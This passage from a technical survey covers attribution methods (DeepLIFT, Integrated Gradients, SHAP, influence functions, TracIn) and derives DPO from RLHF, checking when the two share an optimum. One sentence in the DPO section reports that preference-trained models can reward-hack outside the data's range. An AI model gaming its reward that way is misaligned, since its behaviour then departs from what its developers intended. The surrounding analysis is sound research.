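Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients on most of the image and text classifiers they tested. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. They illustrate the problem with the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which equals 1 at $(2, 1)$. DeepLIFT leaves the gradient of the product unmodified and assigns 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients assigns $\tfrac{3}{4}$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ to $x_2$, which sum to the correct value of 1.

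The paper also proves a limit that applies to all these methods. Suppose that, for every subset of inputs, the contributions must add up to the change in output when that subset is set to zero. The methods meet this requirement only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per input can't describe effects that depend on several inputs at once. When the model does behave linearly, all the methods give the same contributions (with a zero baseline).

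### Accounts that unify more methods

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, take those joint effects as their starting point. They expand the network's output around a baseline as a Taylor series and sort the terms into two kinds. Terms with one input make up its independent effect $\psi$, and terms with several inputs make up the interaction effect $J$ of that set. They prove that fourteen methods compute a weighted sum of these effects:

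$$R_i = \sum_j w_{i,j} \, \psi(j) + \sum_{T} w_{i,T} \, J(T)$$

where $T$ runs over sets of two or more inputs. In their example, a classifier scores an image as a study room by the formula $3b + 2dlb$, where $b$, $d$ and $l$ are 1 if a book, a desk and a lamp are present. With all three present the score is 5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, splits the interaction equally. The book gets $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the others $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each. Occlusion, which removes one input at a time and records the drop in output, gives 5 to the book, 2 to the desk and 2 to the lamp. These add up to 9 because occlusion counts the interaction once for every object involved.

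Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each independent effect entirely to its own input and divide the whole of each interaction among only the inputs involved. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (Rescale) are among the methods that meet these conditions. DeepLIFT can meet them only in networks without products of activations, because of the failure of completeness just described.

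The principles leave open how to split an interaction, which is often the point in dispute. For $S = x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the whole output is one interaction. Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of it to $x_1$ and the Shapley value gives one half, yet both satisfy the principles. The account also relies on a Taylor expansion, which does not strictly apply to ReLUs because they have no derivative at zero. Deng and colleagues use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks. But softplus is a poor guide to how ε-LRP behaves in those networks. With ReLUs, ε-LRP is identical to gradient × input. Softplus outputs about 0.69 at zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP fails with it.

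Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to reflect what matters in attribution. Breadth alone is weak evidence of this, as it is for other unified frameworks. Their result is informative because they derive specific weights, which can be used to predict, for instance, when occlusion will overshoot.

Lundberg and Lee had earlier unified six methods, including ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and LIME, in a 2017 paper. LIME switches inputs on and off, records the outputs and fits a weighted linear model to them. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is the only explanation of this additive form that meets a short list of fairness conditions, and that LIME produces it when the fit uses particular weights. They called the resulting attributions SHAP.

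The ReLU network without a bias outputs 0 with both inputs off, 4 with only $x_1$ on, 1 with only $x_2$ on, and 4 with both on. SHAP's weights force the linear model to be exact when both inputs are off and when both are on, so the two contributions must add up to 4. Under that constraint, the best fit to the remaining values, 4 and 1, is $(3.5, 0.5)$. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding each input first and adding it last, which gives the same answer. SHAP therefore disagrees with the four gradient methods, which are identical on this network and give $(4, 0)$. Their agreement follows from their shared form, so it is not independent confirmation that $(4, 0)$ is right.

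Covert, Lundberg and Lee later described 26 methods by how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarize the effects. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju treated eight methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as ways of fitting a simple function to the model near one input. The methods differ in how they define this neighbourhood and measure error, and none fits best for every choice of neighbourhood. It therefore helps to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method.

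### Transformers and revised propagation rules

Transformer language models violate the conditions behind these identities in several places. Their attention layers multiply one set of activations by another. The weights in that product come from a softmax, which turns equal scores, including zeros, into equal positive weights, so the condition $f(0) = 0$ fails. Normalization layers also violate the conditions because they divide activations by a measure of their overall size.

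Suppose a layer divides $x_1$ by the length of the vector $(x_1, x_2)$. At $(3, 4)$ the result is 0.6. Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor doesn't change the result, so the gradient in the direction of the input is zero, and the gradient × input scores, 0.384 and −0.384, sum to zero. A revised rule can treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0 that sum to the layer's output.

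AttnLRP (2024) adapts LRP rules to attention and normalization layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a gradient computed with altered local derivatives at those layers. AttnLRP therefore belongs to the family that Ancona and colleagues described, but it differs from gradient × input, and an experiment can distinguish the two.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports such an experiment on transformers that process data about gene activity in cells. It tests faithfulness by masking genes in the order each method ranks them. AttnLRP did better than gradient × input in three comparisons, scoring 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 against −0.600, −0.121 and 0.268. The scale is specific to this test, so the gaps are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in a language model. The choice among revised rules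 mattered less. On one model, swapping AttnLRP for an alternative rule produced nearly the same ranking of genes, with a correlation of 0.999 when researchers masked genes in the same cells and 0.946 when they used relevance across all cells.

Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers in 2022. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP gave better results in their tests than gradient × input and several methods based on attention weights.

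Revised rules can still leave part of the output unexplained. Many transformers add a vector for each word's position to the vector for the word. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in such models the words' relevance alone does not add up to the output. Like the bias in the worked network, the positions absorb relevance that never appears in the explanation.

### From influence functions to a gradient dot product

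Training-data attribution concerns training examples instead of inputs. The ideal experiment would be to remove one example, retrain the model and measure how its loss on a query changes. Doing this for every example takes far too much compute, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out the derivation. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss $J$ over $N$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\delta$. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

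$$\nabla J(\theta) + \frac{\delta}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\delta$ at $\delta = 0$ shows how the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example corresponds to $\delta = -1$. The loss on a query $z'$ then rises by approximately $1/N$ times

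$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z', \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A high score means the example helped with the query. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes its inverse exactly.

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves $\nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$, the dot product of the two gradients. The same formula appears in TracIn, a method with a different starting point. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by roughly $\eta$ times that dot product. TracIn therefore adds up the products over saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$ of the model, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes:

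$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, \nabla L(z', \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

With one checkpoint, the step size multiplies every TracIn score equally, so TracIn gives the same ranking as the gradient dot product. Up to a constant factor, the dot product is a special case of both TracIn and influence functions. The two methods generally differ because influence functions correct for curvature at the end of training, while TracIn tracks the model during training.

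Setting the Hessian to the identity can change which training example ranks highest. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, and training examples A and B have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The dot product scores A at 3 and B at 1. The influence function scores A at $3/10 = 0.3$ and B at $1/0.1 = 10$, because the second direction is flatter, so removing B moves the parameters much further than removing A does.

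In practice, researchers add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to every curvature so that nearly flat directions do not produce enormous values. With $\lambda = 10$, A scores $3/20 = 0.15$ and B scores about 0.10, which restores the dot product's ranking. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) argues that something similar happens in large networks, because their Hessians have a few large curvatures and a vast number near zero. Damping therefore dominates in most directions, and the inverse approaches $(1/\lambda)$ times the identity. The paper cites earlier work in which a procedure for inverting the Hessian of a 13-billion-parameter model gave the same results as using the identity.

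This reduction depends on the amount of damping and on the directions of the gradients. If the gradients lie mainly in the few sharply curved directions, the correction still affects the score.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, drops the correction for a different reason: it only uses the scores to rank documents. But the correction can change that ranking, as the example with A and B shows, because it doesn't always multiply all scores by the same factor.

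### Whether the curvature correction earns its cost

Better estimates of the Hessian do not necessarily give better attributions, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, and developers rarely train large networks that far. Hong and colleagues tested whether better estimates help on small networks that classify handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times per setting. They measured how well each method predicted the behaviour of models trained on random subsets of the data. The full Hessian did best or nearly so, and K-FAC, which builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from two small matrices, did worst. EK-FAC, which corrects some of K-FAC's scaling errors, did slightly better than K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training neared convergence. These results support work on better curvature estimates, although they compare good estimates with rough ones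 and not with the identity matrix.

*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) used the same kind of retraining test to compare attribution with and without a curvature correction on a small transformer. Over five seeds, the dot product scored 0.586 and the version with a K-FAC-style correction scored 0.641. On a model with 160 million parameters, however, no method's score was distinguishable from noise. *Traceprop* also reduced the computation needed by collecting the necessary statistics during training. This added 2.6% to the training time of a one-billion-parameter model, with about 1.7 points coming from the curvature statistics. An efficient implementation therefore weakens the argument that the correction requires too much computation.

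Tests on practical tasks are less favourable to it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each method could find a few unsafe examples in the data used to fine-tune language models. A harder version added safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples. Another task was to find the training text behind a fact. The table gives results for the dot product, EK-FAC and cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1. A perfect method would score 1 at finding unsafe examples. The fact-tracing scores are the share of relevant documents among the top 50.

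| Task | Model | Dot product | EK-FAC | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | Pythia-1B | 0.522 | 0.571 | 0.584 |
| Unsafe examples | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.550 | 0.609 | 0.686 |
| Unsafe examples, with refusals | Pythia-1B | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.466 |
| Unsafe examples, with refusals | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.302 | 0.334 | 0.510 |
| Fact tracing | Pythia-1B | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.493 |
| Fact tracing | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.584 |

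EK-FAC beat the dot product by at most 0.06 and did slightly worse in two cases. Scaling the gradients, which takes almost no extra computation, helped more in every row. For the Llama model, EK-FAC did best on another fact-tracing measure, based on how high the first relevant document ranks. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter model.

This comparison confounds scaling with curvature, because only the cosine scores use scaled gradients. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scaled the gradients for every method, which isolates the effect of curvature. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For patterns and facts that only the full model had learned, they checked whether each method ranked the removed sentences highly.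 K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. The version that uses the identity in place of a curvature estimate was consistently the weakest. They used one training seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two other choices can matter as much as curvature. The usual loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. They compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

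$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p) \, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

At $p = 0.99$ the usual gradient is a hundredth as large, so a token that states the relevant fact contributes almost nothing to the score once the model has learned it well. Standard methods then average over the whole document, which reduces the token's contribution further.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the plain dot product recovered 1% of the right documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%, all without requiring a Hessian.

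They also ran a retraining test on a separate benchmark of real facts. After removing the documents that each method ranked highest, they retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on those facts fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents that mattered. With the standard choices, accuracy fell by 7 points for the dot product and 30 for EK-FAC. With both changes, it fell by 23 and 46. EK-FAC kept its 23-point lead when both methods received the same improvements, which is good evidence that curvature is worth the extra computation on this task. But if a new method used log-odds and beat the standard dot product by 16 points, none of that gain would come from curvature. A fair test therefore has to give the simpler form the same loss, scaling and choice of tokens.

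Some tasks don't need gradients. BM25 is a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. For one of the grammatical patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, all of BM25's top-ranked sentences were correct, while no gradient method got more than 30% right. BM25 also did well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, because the function names and attribute words in those facts made the right documents easy to find. When Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training text to break such overlaps, BM25 recovered only 24% to 31% of the relevant documents, while cosine similarity between gradients recovered 49% to 63%.

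## Deriving DPO from RLHF and checking each condition

Under certain conditions, the same policy is optimal for both DPO and RLHF. This is a looser relationship than the one between two attribution methods, which can give the same scores on every input. DPO is derived by finding RLHF's optimal policy, solving for the reward in terms of that policy, taking the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair, and fitting the result to preference data.

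### The derivation

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective $J(\pi)$ is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper policy:

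$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies A's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and leaves B's unchanged. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 88% for A and 12% for B.

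Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work, some of it from 2007. They used it in reverse, solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is impractical to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels.

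To write the difference compactly, let $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ be a policy's log-ratio, which is positive when the policy favours the preferred answer. The quantity $\rho$ from the earlier discussion of preference losses is then $\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}}$, and for the best policy

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\delta_{\pi^*} - \delta_{\text{ref}})$$

In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.283 for A and −0.717 for B, which differ by exactly 1.

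Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of $\pi^*$. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi$ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}})}\right)\right]$$

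RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, except that a difference in reward takes the place of DPO's $\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}})$. DPO therefore fits a reward model written in terms of a policy. The same cancellation occurs when people rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

The two methods share an optimum, but they can still perform differently. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a positive-sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. With the true reward, PPO's optimum is the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so PPO fell behind because its training did not reach that optimum.

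### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula by $e^{f(x)}$. They also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, because the shift multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

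Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals the implicit reward of a policy, the one with $Z(x) = 1$. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.283 and −0.717, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. Training a policy instead of a separate reward model can therefore still represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, as long as the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability.

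Other changes to the reward affect both people's choices and the best policy. Doubling the rewards in the example to 2 and 0 raises the chance that a person chooses A from 73% to 88%, and raises A's probability under the best policy from 88% to 98%. A bonus for longer answers also changes both, because it depends on the answer. Since each prompt can have its own shift, we can't use implicit rewards to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

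Rafailov and colleagues note that omitting the normalizing term from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged but can make policy-gradient updates much noisier. The term works like the baselines discussed earlier for REINFORCE.

### Two claims of equivalence

"DPO is equivalent to RLHF" can mean that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same data. It can also mean that this optimum is the best policy for the true reward, the hidden scores behind people's choices. The second claim needs more premises, because the true reward must also be recoverable from the data.

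| Premise dropped | DPO and RLHF with a fitted reward | Best policy for the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow Bradley–Terry | Still share an optimum | Both can miss it, depending on the pairs sampled |
| The policy class can express the optimum | Can have different optima | Neither can match it exactly |
| The data cover the relevant answers | Share a set of optima, but can settle on different ones | The data do not determine it |
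| Each pair has enough labels | Neither has a finite optimum | Both overshoot if training continues |

Each row assumes that the other three premises hold.

### Preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a population with two equally common types of people. For three answers, one type has rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other has 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best by that measure. Each type's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the combined preferences of the population do not.

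With unlimited data, DPO most increases the probability, relative to the reference policy, of the answer with the highest Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to an alternative drawn from the dataset, so it depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In the mixed population, the first answer beats the second 49.8% of the time and the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52.0% of the time. If the first two answers are equally common, DPO ranks the second answer highest when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks the first answer highest when the third makes up 4%.

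Collecting more labels does not remove this effect. No single set of scores fits all three pairs, so the fitted scores are a compromise weighted toward the pairs that appear more often. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. A modest change in how often each alternative appeared changed which response had the highest Borda count.

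They note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. Fitting a reward model to the same labels requires the same compromise, so the two methods still agree, but both differ from the average reward.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one set of scores minimizes the loss on every pair at once, so the frequency of each pair doesn't affect which scores are optimal. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this independence fragile because it relies on a strict model of preferences. They also study repeated training in which the policy helps generate its own next set of pairs. Their analysis, which mainly concerns IPO, shows that the policy can oscillate between rounds or collapse onto a few answers, and they report similar behaviour for DPO.

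Where the preference pairs come from changes DPO's target only when some other premise fails. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arguing that using a fixed dataset is enough to give DPO a different target from RLHF. They compare the DPO loss with a loss averaged over pairs that the current policy generates, and show that the two differ by extra terms. But the same policy can minimize two different losses. Under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF optimum predicts the choice probabilities of every pair exactly, so it minimizes the DPO loss however often each pair appears. Su and colleagues' own theorem shows that it minimizes the other loss too.

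### Policies that cannot express the optimum

DPO and RLHF can give different results when the model is too limited. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and their true rewards are 2, 0 and 0. The best policy then gives A a probability of 79% and splits the rest equally between B and C.

Now suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, 1 and $e^{-\theta}$, so it cannot favour A while keeping B and C equally likely. Maximizing the RLHF objective with the true reward gives A about 78%. DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, divided equally among the three pairs, gives A about 64%. Training DPO only on pairs of A and B would give A 87%, and only on pairs of A and C, 67%.

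The gap arises because RLHF weights each error by how often the policy produces the answer, so an error on the rare answer C has little effect on the objective. DPO weights errors by how often each pair appears in the data. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can capture the structure of people's preferences, and that an explicit reward model can have an advantage when data are scarce or the preference model is wrong.

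### Missing answers and missing labels

If a dataset only compares A with B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same loss as one that gives them 6%, 3% and 91%. A reward model fitted to these data would also have no evidence about C. But RLHF samples answers during training, so a policy that drifted towards C would receive a KL penalty, whereas the DPO loss would not change.

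A related problem, which Raheja and Pochhi point out, is that the implicit reward is undefined for answers with zero probability under the reference policy and poorly calibrated for answers with very low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, warns that both the reward models used in RLHF and direct objectives can lead to reward hacking outside the range of the preference data. One remedy is to change DPO's penalty from the KL divergence to a chi-squared divergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that this version is provably robust to over-optimization, unlike standard DPO.

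Even when every pair appears, one label may be weak evidence of how strongly people prefer an answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of preference datasets use a single rater or publish only an aggregate choice, and they warn against confusing one person's choice with a unanimous preference. If the true reward gap is 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and for $\beta = 0.1$ the best value of $\rho$ is 10. With a single label, the observed rate is 100% or 0%, and no finite $\rho$ fits either. Even with five labels, the observed rate is still 100% or 0% about 21% of the time.

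A separate reward model has the same problem, since one label per pair pushes its reward gap towards infinity. In practice, developers stop training early, and similar pairs with opposite labels can also limit the gap. Either effect may be stronger in one method than in the other. Theoretical work sometimes excludes the problem by assumption. For instance, *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) assumes that the DPO loss on the training data reaches its minimum. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticizes DPO-style methods for treating labels as certain even when the datasets record disagreement.

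### The claim that equivalence depends on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose another premise: the reference policy must be good enough. Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy, which gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the sum is negative, and the best RLHF policy also favours the rejected answer. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair in the dataset.

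*FestDPO* (2026) gives the standard view that the two methods share an optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, with no condition on the quality of the reference policy. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution used to derive DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and say that the condition is needed only for the objectives to be equivalent. The case for the condition therefore depends on the proof of the theorem in Appendix D.3.

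The first half of the proof shows that the methods share an optimum if the condition holds. It has three steps: $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive, $\pi^*$ reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and no other log-ratios achieve as low a loss, because the loss is strictly convex. The last two steps are enough to prove the result, and neither requires the condition. The second step holds because $\beta(\delta_{\pi^*} - \delta_{\text{ref}}) = \Delta r$ for any reference policy that gives both answers nonzero probability.

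The second half assumes that the condition fails for some pair and tries to show that the optima differ. Yang and colleagues take the best RLHF policy and raise its log-ratio on that pair by $2\epsilon$. They calculate that the DPO loss changes in proportion to

$$\log \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r + 2\beta\epsilon)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is negative, so the RLHF optimum does not minimize the DPO loss. But $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ does not appear in the expression, so the same calculation would work for a pair that meets the condition, which would contradict the first half of the theorem.

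The two halves conflict because they make different assumptions about the labels. The first half uses Bradley–Terry probabilities, under which people sometimes choose the lower-reward answer. The second includes only labels that favour the higher-reward answer, as if everyone always chose it. Including labels that favour the lower-reward answer adds a loss that rises as the log-ratio grows, and at the RLHF optimum this rise balances the fall in loss from the other labels.

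### Testing the condition on numbers

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true reward gap of 1, the condition requires a reference log-ratio above −10. A reference log-ratio of −15 fails the condition, and the log-ratio at the RLHF optimum is −15 + 10 = −5. A reference log-ratio of −5 meets the condition, and the log-ratio at the RLHF optimum is 5.

The table shows the DPO loss at several policy log-ratios. The third column uses Bradley–Terry labels, which favour the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. The fourth column uses one fixed label that favours the higher-reward answer.

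| Policy log-ratio, reference at −15 | Policy log-ratio, reference at −5 | Loss with Bradley–Terry labels | Loss with one fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −5 | 5 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.605 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.855 | 0.049 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, the loss is lowest at a log-ratio of −5 for the first reference policy and 5 for the second. These are the RLHF optima, so the methods agree whether or not the condition holds. With one fixed label, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows for both reference policies, so DPO has no finite optimum even when the condition holds.

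The reference policy therefore does not determine whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum. With one fixed label, the mismatch arises because RLHF uses the true reward gap of 1 in the comparison, while DPO uses labels that imply an infinite gap. A reward model fitted to those labels would also have no finite optimum.

The condition does determine whether the shared optimum ranks the two answers as people do. At a log-ratio of −5, the policy is about 148 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the preferred one. Training still made a large difference, because the reference policy was about 3.3 million times as likely to produce the rejected answer.

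Chen, Malladi and colleagues had published a formula for this shared optimum two years earlier. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They state it for both DPO and RLHF, with no condition on the quality of the reference policy, and say it also follows easily from prior work. In the example, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is $e$, and raising it to the tenth power adds 10 to the log-ratio.

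### When the shared optimum favours the rejected answer

Yang and colleagues are right to draw attention to this outcome, because a developer who sees the DPO loss falling may assume that the model now favours the preferred answers, when it may only favour them more than the reference policy did. They report that 45.5% of preference pairs fail the condition at $\beta = 0.1$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model.

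That figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The average value of $\Delta r/\beta$ in their data is 0.20, so the average reward gap is 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that small means people choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time. Larger gaps would reduce failures but probably not eliminate them, because the reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 47.

A negative log-ratio is not always a fault. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens, so long answers tend to have low probabilities, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually longer. They do not recommend ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges preferred the model's answers rose together while the policy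 was near the reference policy, but moved in opposite directions once it was far away.

They also found that trained models fall well short of the shared optimum. Four models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. The exact optimum's median accuracy over a range of $\beta$ values was 93% to 99%, depending on the model. These medians are far more optimistic than Yang and colleagues' 45.5% failure rate. The two estimates use different data, and both depend on the size of the reward gaps, which single labels do not measure.

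Yang and colleagues offer one explanation for slow progress. The DPO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, which shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In the numerical example, this factor falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.18 when the policy gives both answers equal probability. Starting from a reference log-ratio of −50, it would fall to 0.007. Training can therefore stall on pairs that the reference policy ranks very badly, even if the labels imply a much higher log-ratio.

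Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from $\beta\rho$ inside the DPO loss, so the policy must move further towards the preferred answer. In the example with Bradley–Terry labels, any margin above 0.5 makes the optimum favour the preferred answer. This optimum differs from that of standard RLHF, so CPO changes the objective rather than restoring a lost equivalence. A developer may still prefer the new objective, especially if the reference policy is poor.

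To test such cases, Yang and colleagues trained reference policies on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred each model's answers to a baseline's, adjusting for length. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the original reference policy and an earlier judge, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. These results are good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. They do not show whether DPO and RLHF have different optima, because no model in the comparison was trained with RLHF.

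## Why equivalent reward models judge new answers differently

Developers can use the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy to choose among candidate answers or to label new preference pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) confirms in a lemma that an optimal policy's implicit reward matches the reward it was optimized for, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, so in theory the two rank answers to the same prompt identically. In practice, an implicit reward model and a separate, "explicit" one often rank new answers differently, even when researchers train both from the same starting model, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss.

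### Two ways to compute a reward

A language model represents the text it has processed so far as a hidden state, which is a vector of activations. An explicit reward model takes the hidden state $h(x,y)$ at the end of the prompt and answer and multiplies it by a learned vector $u$, known as a linear head:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

An implicit reward model keeps the language model's original final layer, which turns the hidden state before each token into probabilities for the next token. Its reward is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

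$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \sum_k \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\big]$$

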